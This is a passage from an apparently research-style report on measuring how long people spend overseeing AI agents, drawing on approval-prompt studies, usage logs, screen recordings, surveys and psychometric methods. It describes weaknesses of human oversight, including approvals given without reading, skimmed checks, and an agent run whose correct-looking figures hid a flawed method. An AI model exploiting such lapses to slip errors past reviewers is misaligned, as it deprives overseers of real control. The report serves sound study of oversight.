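- They approve most commands unread and judge the rest as before. Both rates fall in proportion, and they refuse about 0.9 percent of safe commands.

Clearer approval prompts would help people who can't recognise a dangerous command, but not people who have stopped reading the prompts. Anthropic did not publish how often its testers refused safe commands, so its figures can't be used to tell these two problems apart.

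An approval prompt stays until someone answers it, unlike the pointer in Mackworth's test, which moved on whether or not anyone was looking. Testers therefore had to click to let a dangerous command through. The failure may have less to do with staying alert than with habit, as when people dismiss a security warning they have seen many times.

Watching an agent live is closer to the clock test, because the agent carries on while the person looks away. *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (2026) found that people waiting for an agent divide their attention, since it may finish, get stuck or ask a question at any moment. Sidecar, a tool that gives them suggestions and decisions to consider while they wait, appeared to reduce the time they spent away from the agent's browser tab. Time on the tab doesn't show whether they caught more of the agent's mistakes.

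## Oversight time at work: logs, recordings, surveys and interviews

Nearly all the times reported so far come from people who were asked by a researcher to check something. At work, people decide for themselves whether to check an agent and for how long, and nobody times them, so researchers have to work out the time from logs, screen recordings, surveys and interviews. Logs give exact times, but only for what happens inside the agent's software. Screen recordings also capture reading and editing outside it. Surveys and interviews can cover checks that leave no record, but they depend on what people remember.

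### What the logs of coding agents record

Claude Code's logs record precisely how long the agent works. In Anthropic's February 2026 autonomy study, the median turn stayed at about 45 seconds for months, while the longest turns grew. The 99.9th percentile of turn length rose from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes by January, and later fell to about 42. The rise was smooth across model releases, so Anthropic doubts that better models alone explain it.

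Those minutes measure the agent's time, but the study also counted how often people approved actions or interrupted the agent. People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20 percent of sessions, and people with 750 sessions did so in more than 40 percent. Interruptions also rose, from 5 percent of turns among new users to around 9 percent among experienced ones.

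Anthropic attributes this to a change of strategy, but the approval figures may instead reflect heavy users who trusted the agent more from the start. The figures cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions when the study came out had averaged about five a day.

The interruptions are also weaker evidence of oversight than they look, because only 32 percent of them supplied missing technical context or a correction. In 17 percent the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7 percent the person already had enough help to carry on alone. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, reports that a typical session has about four turns. In sessions of that length, a 9 percent rate means only about one interruption every three sessions.

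Anthropic's staff intervened an average of 5.4 times per session in August 2025 and 3.3 times in December, while Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. They probably had less to correct. But an intervention can be a single "yes" or the result of forty minutes' reading, so fewer interventions don't necessarily mean less oversight time.

Logs from customers who connect their own software to Claude are even harder to interpret. People had some involvement in 87 percent of the agents' actions on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and in 67 percent on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows. However, a customer may review the finished work in another system, where Anthropic can't see it. Claude also did the classifying, and for privacy reasons the researchers couldn't inspect the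 underlying data by hand.

### Waiting is not reviewing

SyFI TraceLab, a University of Washington project, measures how long coding agents wait for a person's next message. Its public dataset contains about 665,000 steps from sessions with Claude and with OpenAI's Codex. The median wait was 86 seconds. One wait in ten lasted more than about 15 minutes, one in a hundred lasted more than 11 hours, and the longest lasted about 31 days.

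| Length of wait | Share of all waits, Claude / Codex | Share of total waiting time, Claude / Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 5 minutes | 79.6% / 69.8% | 2.8% / 1.5% |
| Up to 1 hour | 96.4% / 94.9% | 11.6% / 8.9% |

About one wait in twenty lasts more than an hour, and these waits account for about 90 percent of the idle time. They raise the mean wait to about 40 minutes, almost thirty times the median. Treating the mean as review time would therefore greatly overestimate the time people spend overseeing agents.

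If an agent finishes at six in the evening, and the developer reads its work for two minutes at nine the next morning and then replies, TraceLab records a wait of about fifteen hours, although only two minutes of that was oversight.

Even a short wait may include no checking, because the person also has to think about what they want next and type it. Often the agent has stopped because it needs something, such as a password, and the time the person spends finding it isn't review. In Anthropic's autonomy study, Claude Code stopped to offer a choice between approaches in 35 percent of cases and to ask for missing passwords or access in 12 percent.

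Waiting time can also leave out real oversight. It excludes anything people read while the agent is still working. TraceLab records a wait only when another message follows, so it misses what may well be the most careful check, the last one in a session, after which a satisfied user closes the window.

Running several agents at once distorts the total further. If four agents finish at noon and their user spends ten minutes on each in turn, the waits are 10, 20, 30 and 40 minutes, which add up to 100 minutes even though the user worked for 40.

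Measured waiting time also depends on how a wait is defined. TraceLab used to count only the time from a model's last output to the message that set it working again, which missed much of Codex's idle time. It now counts from any previous event, and by that measure waiting for the human makes up about 90 percent of session length for Claude and 94 percent for Codex. The difference between the two columns deserves little weight, because TraceLab's commentary is inconsistent about which product's users typically answer faster.

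Short waits are more informative than long ones because they set a tighter limit on how long a person can have spent on the finished turn before replying. At 250 words a minute, a person who replies within 86 seconds has time to read about 360 words. In Anthropic's study of 400,000 sessions, an average turn involved about ten actions and 2,400 words of output. The comparison is loose because the 86 seconds is a median and the 2,400 words is an average from different users, and people may have read some of the output as it appeared. Still, it suggests that people often reply without having read most of what the agent wrote.

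The unread output is likely to include decisions the agent made. People made about 70 percent of the decisions about what to do in those sessions, but only 20 percent of the decisions about how to do it, such as which files to change. Users who seemed expert had the best chance of judging those choices, but they also had the most to read. Their sessions produced 3,200 words per prompt, compared with about 600 for novices.

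### Recordings of developers at work

Screen recordings capture activity that message logs miss, such as scrolling through a file. METR used recordings in a randomised trial, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025). Sixteen developers brought 246 real tasks from software projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each task. Most worked in Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, using Claude models of the time.

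The developers took 19 percent longer to complete tasks with AI. They had expected it to reduce their time by 24 percent, and afterward they still believed it had reduced their time by 20 percent.

On tasks where they could use AI, developers spent about 9 percent of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output. For a task that takes 100 minutes without AI and 119 with it, that is about 11 minutes. Without the review, the task would still take 108 minutes, so review can't account for the whole delay. Developers also spent time writing prompts and waiting for results.

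The 9 percent figure depends on how the researchers labelled the recordings. A developer reading a function that the AI has just changed may be checking the change or planning the next one, and the screen looks the same in both cases. The figure also applies to tools that did far less per prompt than current agents do. The share could be much higher today because agents write more of the code, or lower because people have stopped reading it.

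The random assignment is as valuable as the recordings, because in ordinary work people choose which jobs to give an agent, and they tend to choose ones that are easy to check. Review times measured in ordinary work would therefore probably rise if people delegated everything.

This kind of selection made the results of METR's second experiment unreliable. METR began the experiment in August 2025 and reported on it in February 2026. Developers who had taken part in the first trial took an estimated 18 percent less time with AI, and newly recruited ones 4 percent less, but neither result ruled out a slowdown. Many participants had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, which probably hid some of the benefit. Some also ran several agents at once, which made it unclear how much time they had spent on each task.

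*Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) instead used a language model to estimate, from session transcripts, how long the same work would have taken without AI. The model had to ignore requests that the user later abandoned and repairs to trivial bugs that an experienced engineer would never have introduced. The author compared the model's estimates with 34 made by people, most of them judging their own sessions.

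Those exclusions make sense for estimating unaided time, but the minutes a person spends finding an agent's trivial bug are oversight time. Researchers using transcripts therefore need to measure separately what the human did. Otherwise, an agent that makes many small mistakes could look as helpful as one that makes none.

### When a review pays for itself

OpenAI's GDPval (2025) tests models on realistic work from 44 occupations, with experts judging the documents, spreadsheets and other files the models produce. On average, experts took 404 minutes to do a task themselves and 109 minutes to review a model's version.

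These times fit the rule given earlier for checking single answers. If *H* is the time a person needs to do the task, *R* the time to review the model's output and *w* the chance that the output is usable, delegating takes *R* + (1 − *w*)*H* on average and saves time only if

*R* < *wH*.

Dividing 109 by 404 gives 0.27, so at these averages the output has to be usable more than 27 percent of the time:

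| Chance that the output is usable | Average time with review | Compared with doing the task alone |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 432 minutes | 28 minutes longer |
| 40% | 351 minutes | 53 minutes shorter |
| 90% | 149 minutes | 255 minutes shorter |
| 100% | 109 minutes | 295 minutes shorter |

The last row shows the maximum speedup. Even with a perfect model, a person who spends 109 minutes reviewing each output works only 3.7 times as fast as before. Review is then the only work left, so the person can save more time only by shortening or skipping it.

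Instead of doing the task after a failure, the person could ask the model to try again. If each attempt has the same independent chance of success, they will review 1/*w* attempts on average, which takes *R*/*w*. At a 40 percent chance of success, that is about 273 minutes instead of 351. The break-even point stays the same, because *R*/*w* is less than *H* exactly when *R* is less than *wH*. In practice, a model that has misunderstood a task once may misunderstand it again, so the real saving will be smaller.

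The rule leaves out the time it takes to write the request, and it assumes a failed output is worthless. Someone who can fix a bad draft faster than they can start over will break even sooner. GDPval's graders were also judging work for a test. Someone who asked for the file and knows what it is for might need less time to review it, or more if their name will be on it.

Its most important assumption is that the review catches every unusable output. Suppose a model is right 90 percent of the time, and a reviewer skims in 55 minutes and catches half of the failures. The average time falls from 149 minutes to about 75, plus any time later spent fixing missed failures. One task in twenty now contains a missed failure, so skimming saves time only if such a failure takes less than about 25 hours to fix. Skimming may therefore be a reasonable choice for a rough internal draft, but it would be a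 terrible one when a missed failure could mean a deleted customer database.

### What companies and their staff report

The most detailed workplace data come from Anthropic, a company that makes agents. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August 2026, the agents employees were directing interactively worked six hours for every hour the employees worked. The study used usage logs, calendars, surveys and 17 in-depth interviews, according to 华尔街见闻's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告* (2026), a Chinese news account.

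Employees have responded with what Wilmers and colleagues call "meta-work", such as monitoring agents and building tools that make their work visible. Meta-work rose from 10 to 22 percent of employees' interactive Claude sessions, according to the Fortune article *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (Hochstein, 2026) notes that the share was highest in the infrastructure group, at 29 percent. It also lists examples from the study, in which employees wrote specifications for runs with many agents, gave agents performance reviews, and built an agent to sort the requests of other agents.

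Much of this is oversight, but the 22 percent is a share of sessions, not of working time. One session might take all day to produce a monitoring tool, and another might take a minute to ask what an agent did overnight. The figure also leaves out employees who read an agent's code in an editor without opening a session. The increase suggests that employees are putting more effort into managing agents, but it doesn't show how many hours they spend on it or how many mistakes they catch.

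Quiroz-Gutierrez also reports that agents spent 80 percent of elapsed session time waiting for human input, which Anthropic treats as evidence that human attention is the bottleneck. It probably is in part. But TraceLab found an even higher share, with most of the waiting in gaps of more than an hour, and a high share can come from sessions left open overnight as well as from overworked reviewers. Hochstein points out that the study doesn't discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business.

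Wilmers and colleagues also estimated how long it would take employees to read everything their agents write. They multiplied the average output per session by 0.75 words per token (the units in which models process text) and assumed a reading speed of 250 words a minute. Hochstein gives the results for four groups:

| Group | Hours needed to read one week's output |
|---|---|
| Marketing and communications | 12 |
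| Legal, policy and trust | 26 |
| Finance and accounting | 43 |
| Engineering and research | 424 |

A week has 168 hours. These estimates are based on how much there is to read, and nobody timed anyone reading it. Reading all of it would also be wasteful, since Zhang and colleagues found that only about a quarter of a web agent's steps mattered for checking its answer. But a quarter of 424 hours is still 106 hours, and code takes longer to read than ordinary prose. Engineers at Anthropic must therefore leave most of their agents' output unread or have other agents read it.

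In August 2025, Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them for *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic*. They reported using Claude in 59 percent of their work on average, but more than half said they could "fully delegate" only 0 to 20 percent of it. Some took that phrase to mean that the work needed no checking, and others took it to mean that the work needed only a light check. The questionnaire, Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey*, offered answers in bands of 20 percentage points, so the lowest band covers both people who could delegate nothing and people who could delegate a full day's work each week.

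The same survey found a small average reduction in time spent on most kinds of task, along with a larger increase in output. But some people spent much more time on a task when they used Claude, and they usually said this was because they had to clean up its code and needed more effort to understand code they hadn't written. Others spent longer because they tested more thoroughly or kept working on problems they would once have abandoned. Both groups would report "more time", but only the first group's extra time was spent overseeing the agent.

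How people used the saved time is also unclear. Anthropic acknowledges that they may have spent some of it reviewing Claude's output, in which case part of the saving was only time moved from one task to another. It cites METR's trial as a reason to be cautious about its staff's own estimates. The respondents used Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, and agents have since taken on much larger tasks.

The evidence from outside the AI companies is thinner. Glean, which sells AI software to businesses, published a survey that put the time workers spend looking after AI tools at 6.4 hours a week, about a sixth of a 40-hour week. A vendor benefits from a large figure if its product promises to reduce it. Respondents also have to decide whether to count tasks such as rewriting a prompt, correcting a draft or checking a fact, and few people keep a record of any of these. The survey makes it plausible that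 workers notice the time they spend on oversight, but its figure shouldn't be used as an estimate of how long oversight takes.

### How people ration their checking

Interviews can't reliably measure oversight time, but they help explain why it varies so much. Before their Python experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI, eight of them students. The interviewees checked more when the stakes were high, and less when they were in a hurry, found the task dull or had seen the AI do well. One described checking an AI's work at first, then stopping once it had proved reliable.

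A developer can reasonably ignore the code of a script they will run once and throw away. Engineers in Anthropic's 2025 interviews similarly weighed effort against time saved before delegating work. One used Claude wherever "validation effort isn't large in comparison to creation effort", which is the break-even rule. Another rarely used it for jobs that would take less than ten minutes by hand, because it would save so little time.

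People have to estimate the benefit of a check before they know what it would find. Past success is a poor guide if the next task is harder, and a lack of time to check doesn't make an error less likely. One participant in the Python experiment accepted code partly because reproducing the work independently would have taken too long. By the break-even rule, that is a reason to doubt whether delegating the task was worthwhile.

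People also differ in whether they notice that they have stopped checking. One interviewee knew and called it a problem of discipline. Another said they might not realise it when very busy. A third noticed only after an AI had cited an article that didn't exist. Interviews can therefore uncover deliberate shortcuts more easily than unnoticed lapses.

Some evidence suggests that people can judge how carefully they checked one task compared with another. In the Python experiment, 16 participants each fixed one hidden defect and missed the other. They rated their checking 0.93 points more thorough, on a five-point scale, on the task where they fixed the defect. Comparisons between people were much less useful, because someone who gave high ratings didn't necessarily check more than someone who gave low ones. So a worker's remark that they were less careful than usual this week may be more informative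 than a survey that ranks workers by how careful they say they are.

Agents can make it harder for people to ration their attention by making trivial requests sound as urgent as important ones. In a passage Hochstein quotes from Anthropic's study, an engineer at the company compared agents to children. One announces "I need my juice box opened and it's an emergency" in the same tone as another who has cut a finger. The engineer has to look at both requests to find out which one matters. That takes time even when the answer is trivial, and a log would show only a quick reply.

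### Quick checks in a biology laboratory

For *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh (2026) observed a computational biology laboratory that tests how well agents such as Claude Code and Codex do routine research tasks. The team sets a task, lets the agent finish without watching it run, and then examines the output and the records. Passi also co-wrote the developer interviews by Dhanorkar and colleagues and the paper by Mitchell and colleagues, so the three sources are not fully independent.

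In one task, the agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The correct method was to calculate each fly's averages and then average across the group. The agent's final figures fell within the permitted margin, and the scientists at first counted the run as a success. When they went through its steps, they found it had used a single fly to represent the whole group, and that fly happened to move at close to the average speed.

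Comparing the final figures with the permitted margin is quick, but it would have passed this run. Finding the mistake required reconstructing the method, and nothing in the result gave anyone a reason to do that. The same shortcut could easily give a wrong answer on another set of flies. The case also complicates the *w* in the break-even rule, because correct numbers alone did not make the output usable.

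Reconstructing an agent run can take a long time even when the answer fits on one line. Passi and Singh describe a system of five agents that had to find which two US cities where presidents were born are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages, producing a log of 7,230 words. At 250 words a minute, it would take about 29 minutes to read.

Ryo, who led the laboratory's project, had found a faster check for a different task, in which the agent had to label whether a fly's leg was on the ground or in the air at each moment of its walk. Ryo plotted the positions of the left and right front legs over two seconds. A walking fly alternates its legs, so one line should rise as the other falls. If the lines don't follow this pattern, an early step has gone wrong and there is no point in examining the labels.

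A second plot showed the leg's speed with a dotted line at the cutoff, so Ryo could see why the agent had labeled each moment as it did. A more sophisticated classifier might be just as valid, but he could not see the reasons for its labels as directly. Passi and Singh did not time any of this. Glancing at two lines on a plot is clearly quicker than reading a log, but it works only for someone who already knows how flies walk.

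It also works only for some errors. Python numbers list items from zero, while MATLAB, another programming language common in laboratories, numbers them from one. An agent that moves data between them without adjusting for this will shift every label by one video frame, but the program will run without an error message and the lines will still alternate.

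## Whether oversight time can be measured reliably

Ryo probably took a few seconds to glance at two lines on a plot. A stopwatch could have confirmed that, but not whether he had understood the agent's work in that time, or whether he would need as long for the next plot. Validity is about whether the measured time reflects comprehension, and reliability is about whether measuring again would produce the same result. A measurement can have one without the other. For example, a reviewer who approves every run after one second produces highly repeatable times but spends none of that time understanding the work.

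### What the clock records

*A practical introduction to using the drift diffusion model of decision-making* divides response time into the time to take in the material, make a decision and carry out the response. When people respond to letters on a screen, the first and last take a fraction of a second. Someone checking an agent may also wait for a page to load or type out a justification, so the measured time depends on when researchers start and stop the clock. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues included the time spent typing out reasons in their second study but not in their third, which is probably one reason average times fell from between six and nine minutes to under four.

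Measured time also includes periods when nobody is checking anything, such as the 31-day wait in SyFI TraceLab's logs. Researchers can discard long gaps, but a ten-minute cut-off removes long stretches of careful reading as well as lunch breaks, and it still counts two minutes spent answering an unrelated message.

Time limits cause the opposite error. Suppose five people would need 2, 3, 4, 8 and 13 minutes to check a run, an average of 6. With a five-minute limit, like the one Zhang and colleagues used, only three finish, and their average is 3. Counting the other two as five minutes each raises the average to 3.8, still far below 6. The median stays at 4, as long as the researchers record that two people needed more than five minutes.

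Average times that include only correct answers can make a better display look slower. If an old display lets people solve only the easy cases, in one minute each, and a new one lets them solve the hard cases too, in three minutes each, the average goes up even though nobody has become slower. The times from Zhang and colleagues cover only correct trials, but the time saved was nearly the same across all trials, so this problem doesn't seem to have affected their result.

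Researchers also drop participants who seem to have been distracted. Lage and colleagues left out six people who had passed the practice questions but then spent more than five minutes on a single question, assuming something had distracted them. That is reasonable in a study of how people read rules, but a study of oversight needs to measure distraction too.

Finally, people can decide before they understand. Karşılar, Simen and colleagues (2014) explain in *Speed accuracy trade-off under response deadlines* that the best strategy in a task with a deadline is to demand less and less evidence as time runs out, because a poorly supported answer is worth more than no answer. Late answers then rest on weaker evidence than they would without the deadline. Some people may stop early even when they have plenty of time. One participant in the third study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues remarked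 that they could shut their brain off when using such systems. In either case, the measured time ends when the person answers, so it looks like the time taken for a quick check.

### Stopwatches, logs, recordings, eye tracking and self-report

| Method | What it captures | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Stopwatch or on-screen timer | The whole check, from a fixed start to a fixed answer | Can't separate reading from daydreaming |
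| Interaction logs | Every click, command and reply, for thousands of people | Reading and thinking leave no entry |
| Coded screen recordings | Which page or file was open, including outside the agent's software | Checking and planning can look the same on screen, and coding is slow |
| Eye tracking | Where a person looked, and for how long | People can look at an error without recognising it |
| Self-report | Checks that left no record, and the reasons for them | People misjudge time |

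Self-report is the weakest of these methods for measuring time. The developers in METR's 2025 trial believed that AI had made them faster when it had made them slower. Eye tracking did not reliably distinguish people who repaired a hidden defect from people who missed it in the Python experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues.

Timing people's checks and recording their screens can explain more together than either method alone. Zhang and colleagues did both, and had two researchers code the recordings. With the plainer interface, 39 percent of people's moves were between the agent's answer and an outside browser, compared with about 10 percent with HANSEL, a tool that rebuilds the pages an agent used. The timings showed that people saved time with HANSEL, and the recordings showed that much of the saving probably came from less cross-checking. How much of that saving is a real gain depends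 on how many errors the cross-checking would have caught.

None of the five methods measures comprehension directly. The closest substitute is to make people say what is wrong and where, as Zhou and colleagues did with maths solutions, so that they get no credit for correctly guessing that a solution is wrong.

### How a faster display can be a worse one

Imagine two equally skilled reviewers, Ana and Ben, who each check 100 agent runs, 10 of them wrong. Ana has a detailed display and Ben has a short summary. Neither rejects any correct runs. Both then check another 100 runs at the other's speed:

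| Reviewer and display | Time per run | Wrong runs caught |
|---|---|---|
| Ana, detailed, at her own speed | 4 minutes | 8 of 10 |
| Ben, summary, at his own speed | 2 minutes | 4 of 10 |
| Ana, detailed, at Ben's speed | 2 minutes | 6 of 10 |
| Ben, summary, at Ana's speed | 4 minutes | 5 of 10 |

When each person works at their own speed, Ben finishes 200 minutes earlier but misses four more errors. The detailed display is better at both speeds. The summary looked fast because it led Ben to stop early, so readers of a study that reported only time would wrongly prefer it.

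Most experiments contain only the first two rows. Heitz (2014) points out in *The speed-accuracy tradeoff* that average time and accuracy at a single speed mix up how hard the task is with how cautious people choose to be. Telling people to be both fast and accurate doesn't help. Heitz quotes an older complaint that such instructions are "internally inconsistent", since each person has to decide how much accuracy to give up for speed.

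### Fixed deadlines

The most direct remedy is to collect the missing data. Researchers first measure how long people take without a limit. They then set several deadlines across that range and measure accuracy at each, presenting the deadlines in random order so that improvement from practice isn't mistaken for an effect of time. According to Heitz, three deadlines are enough to describe mathematically how accuracy changes with time, and some studies use five to eight. Very short deadlines make people guess, and very long ones have no effect.

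A curve of accuracy against response time can show differences that an average misses. In one experiment Heitz describes, people with high and low working memory had to identify a letter surrounded by distracting letters, with deadlines between 200 and 700 milliseconds. Both groups were near chance when they answered very fast, and they did equally well when they had enough time. They differed only in how quickly their accuracy rose in between.

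Deadlines can greatly affect how long people take to make a judgment. In *Global gain modulation generates time-dependent urgency during perceptual choice in humans*, 21 people judged which way a cloud of dots was moving. A heavy penalty for answering after 1.4 seconds cut their median time from 1.19 to 0.70 seconds, and their accuracy fell from 86.8 to 77.8 percent.

People who know the deadline can plan to cut corners. A researcher could instead make them answer at a signal they can't predict, such as hiding an agent's trace without warning after one, two or four minutes. The drawback, Heitz notes, is that people who have already decided must wait for the signal. *Neither measurement error nor speed–accuracy trade-offs explain the difficulty* describes the reverse approach, which holds accuracy steady and adjusts the time. The time limit gets shorter when a person answers nearly everything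 correctly and longer when they don't, and the limit they end up with is their score.

### Combined scores

Using deadlines multiplies the number of trials needed, so many researchers prefer to combine time and accuracy into one score. The oldest common score is inverse efficiency, which is the mean time for correct answers divided by the share of answers that are correct, so a lower score is better.

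Inverse efficiency can favor speed over accuracy, as Ana and Ben's scores show. If every check takes the same time and accuracy means the detection rate, Ana scores 4/0.8 = 5 and Ben scores 2/0.4 = 5, a tie. When Ana hurries, her score improves to 2/0.6 = 3.3, although her display is the same and she misses twice as many errors. With overall accuracy instead, Ana is right 98 percent of the time and Ben 94 percent, so they score 4.1 and 2.1. Ben now looks about twice as good, because missed errors hardly affect overall accuracy when most runs are fine. *A Systematic Investigation of Accuracy and Response Time Based Measures* found a similar bias towards speed in experiments on how well people compare quantities, where inverse efficiency mainly tracked response time.

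Two newer scores put time and accuracy on a common scale before combining them. The linear integrated speed-accuracy score (LISAS) is the mean time plus the error rate, with the error rate multiplied by the ratio of the two standard deviations. The balanced integration score (BIS) is standardised accuracy minus standardised time. In *On the Utility of Integrated Speed-Accuracy Measures*, Vandierendonck (2021) tested these and three other scores in simulations. LISAS and BIS were unaffected by people's caution only when gains in speed and losses in accuracy exactly cancelled out. In the more realistic simulations, every score changed with caution.

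All the scores still detected the effect under study when each person saw the conditions in random order, because hasty and careful spells then affected both conditions equally. Randomizing the order of the displays is therefore more useful than choosing the perfect formula, but it can't help if the display itself makes people hasty, as Ben's did.

Vandierendonck invented LISAS. Liesefeld and Janczyk invented BIS, and their 2022 paper, *Same same but different*, defends it as the better choice for comparing groups of people who differ in caution. But BIS averages zero in every sample, so scores from different studies can't be compared. These scores also leave out the harm a missed error does, which may be a wrong pizza or a deleted database. An overseer who has to weigh minutes against errors needs to see the two separately.

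### Models of the decision

Psychologists can also try to separate caution from ability with a model. In the drift-diffusion model, a person choosing between two answers accumulates noisy evidence until it reaches one of two boundaries, and then gives the answer that belongs to that boundary. *An EZ Bayesian hierarchical drift diffusion model for response time and accuracy* notes that people in effect make two decisions, when to respond and what to respond. The model has four main parameters:

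- The drift rate, *v*, is how fast evidence builds up. It is higher for easier tasks and more capable people.
- The boundary separation, *a*, is how much evidence the person demands before answering, which represents caution.
- The starting point, *z*, is how far the person leans towards one answer beforehand. A reviewer who expects the agent to be right starts closer to "accept".
- The non-decision time, *t*₀, covers taking in the material and making the response.

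With a neutral starting point and the noise fixed at 1, the chance of a right answer is

1 / (1 + e^(−*va*)),

and the average decision time is

(*a* / 2*v*) × (1 − e^(−*va*)) / (1 + e^(−*va*)).

A person with *v* = 1 and *a* = 2 is right 88 percent of the time and takes 0.76 seconds to decide. If the same person halves *a*, decisions take only 0.23 seconds, but accuracy falls to 73 percent. Someone with *v* = 2 and *a* = 1 takes 0.19 seconds and is right 88 percent of the time. The last two times are almost the same, but the first is short because the person is careless and the second because the person is good at the task.

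The model has changed how psychologists interpret slowness in older people. *Age differences in diffusion model parameters* (Theisen, Lerche and colleagues, 2020) combined results from about 1,500 people. Older adults were more cautious than younger adults and had much longer non-decision times. They accumulated evidence more slowly in perception and memory tasks, but faster when telling words from non-words. The researchers found signs of publication bias, so the sizes of these differences are uncertain.

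The model doesn't suit most agent oversight. It assumes a single-stage decision with constant parameters, and researchers have traditionally used it for tasks that take less than 1.5 seconds on average. Theisen and colleagues cite evidence that it also works for decisions lasting several seconds. That might include approving a one-line command, but not a four-minute review in which someone opens a page, compares two prices, returns to the trace and starts again.

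### Whether a second measurement would agree

Oversight times are skewed, with many short checks and a few very long ones. In a small sample, one long check can shift the mean by more than the effect under study. The median is less sensitive to long checks, and so is the average of the logarithms of the times. Differences between log averages can be converted to ratios, such as "a quarter less time". The ordinary mean still matters for planning because long checks use up working hours.

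The tasks vary as well as the people. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, three of the eight tasks took a significantly different amount of time from the first. Everyone did the tasks in the same order, so practice may explain some of these differences. Practice shouldn't have favoured either interface much, because people alternated between the two and half started with each.

Even a result that appears in every experiment may be no use for comparing individuals. Hedge, Powell and Sumner (2017), in *The reliability paradox*, tested students on seven well-known psychological tasks and repeated the tests about three weeks later. One was the Stroop task, in which people name the colour of a word's letters and are slower when the word itself names a different colour. Almost everybody shows this effect. Hedge and colleagues asked whether the people with the largest effect in the first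 session also had the largest in the second. They measured this as

reliability = variance between people / (variance between people + error variance + variance between sessions).

A reliability of 1 means perfect agreement. The Stroop slowdown had a reliability of 0.60 in one group of students and 0.66 in another. A similar slowdown caused by distracting arrows had reliabilities of 0.40 and 0.57. People's tendency to respond faster to a large letter than to the small letters that compose it was strong in both sessions, but its reliability was 0.

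An average effect is easiest to detect when everyone shows it to about the same degree, but people who hardly differ are hard to rank. Suppose a display saves 40 seconds on average, people's true savings have a standard deviation of 5 seconds, and measurement error has a standard deviation of 10 seconds. Reliability is then only 25/(25 + 100) = 0.2, even though with 14 people the average saving is more than 13 times its standard error. If true savings had a standard deviation of 20 seconds instead, reliability would rise to 0.8, but the average saving would be only about 7 times its standard error. Krajcsi (2026), in *Reliability and statistical power*, makes the same point more generally. Measurement error makes it harder both to rank people and to detect an average effect, while true differences between people make ranking easier and detection harder.

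Ranking people by the difference between two times is often less reliable than ranking them by either time alone. In the first group of students, response times had a reliability of 0.74 with helpful arrows and 0.66 with distracting ones, but the difference between them had a reliability of only 0.40. Subtraction removes much of the difference between generally fast and slow people but leaves the error. A reviewer's speed may therefore be fairly stable even when the time that reviewer saves with a new display varies.

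So a company can have good evidence that a display saves time on average but no basis for judging which employees it helps. According to *Clarifying the reliability paradox*, poor reliability also shrinks the measured differences between groups, such as novices and experts.

*A measure of reliability convergence to select and optimize cognitive tasks* shows that reliability rises with the number of trials, though stable scores may require more than one session. In the example with the 40-second saving, raising reliability from 0.2 to 0.8 would take 16 times as many checks per person. Careful design can reduce the number of trials needed, and *Calibration of cognitive tests to address the reliability paradox for decision-conflict tasks* reports reliable individual scores from fewer than 100 trials per task. Those trials are short, though, while a hundred checks of a web agent at four minutes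 each would take nearly seven hours.

### How many people an experiment needs

Estimating an average saving also takes more data than most experiments have collected. Suppose one group uses the old display, another uses the new one, and each person checks a single run. For an 80 percent chance of detecting a true difference *δ* at the usual 5 percent significance level, when times have a standard deviation *σ*, each group needs about

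*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × *σ*² / *δ*² ≈ 15.7 × *σ*² / *δ*².

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found a difference of 11.6 seconds with a standard deviation of about 76 seconds, and detecting it would take about 670 people per group. Zhang and colleagues found a difference of 37 seconds with a standard deviation of about 57 seconds, which would take about 37 people per group. The second difference needs far fewer people because it is roughly three times as large, and the required sample size falls with the square of the difference.

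Neither study recruited that many, with 12 and 14 participants, but each person did four checks with each interface. Comparing people with themselves removes the differences between fast and slow readers. If a person's times with the two displays have a correlation *r*, and each person does *k* checks with each display, the total number of people needed is about

*N* = 15.7 × (1 − *r*) × *σ*² / (*k* × *δ*²).

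Neither paper gives *r* for single checks, so the figures below assume that it is 0.5:

| Design | People in total, 11.6-second difference | People in total, 37-second difference |
|---|---|---|
| Two groups, one check each | about 1,350 | about 75 |
| Same people, one check per display | about 340 | about 19 |
| Same people, four checks per display | about 84 | about 5 |

The formula is too optimistic for samples as small as five, but it shows why 14 people could be enough to detect the larger saving while 12 were far too few to detect the smaller one.

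It also assumes that everyone saves the same amount. If true savings varied between people with a standard deviation of 30 seconds, detecting an average saving of 11.6 seconds would require more than 50 people, however many runs each of them checked. Eight tasks also can't represent everything people ask of web agents, even with more participants.

People can't check the same run twice without remembering the answer, so each interface needs its own runs. Both research teams balanced which tasks went with which interface so that neither would look better just because its tasks were easier.

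### A minimum protocol

Measuring oversight time reliably requires planting errors at a known rate, because researchers can't calculate a detection rate without knowing how many errors there were. The planted errors should resemble the ones agents really make, including omissions, and should do no harm if someone approves them. Participants shouldn't know the error rate, and it should be low, because people catch a smaller share of errors when errors are rare. But a low rate requires many more checks. Showing that a display raises the detection rate from 54 to 70 percent takes about 140 wrong runs per display, even if every judgement is independent. That means 280 checks per display if half the runs are wrong, but 2,800 if one in twenty is wrong, which takes nearly 190 hours at four minutes per check. A practical compromise is to compare displays at a high error rate and then test the better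 one at a realistic rate.

Researchers should report time and detection rate together, along with the share of correct runs that people rejected. They should include times from all trials, even those that ended in a wrong answer or hit a time limit, and state exactly when the clock started and stopped. Detection rates need margins of error too. In the third study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, people caught 13 of 24 errors with each interface, which is compatible with a true rate from about 35 to 72 percent.

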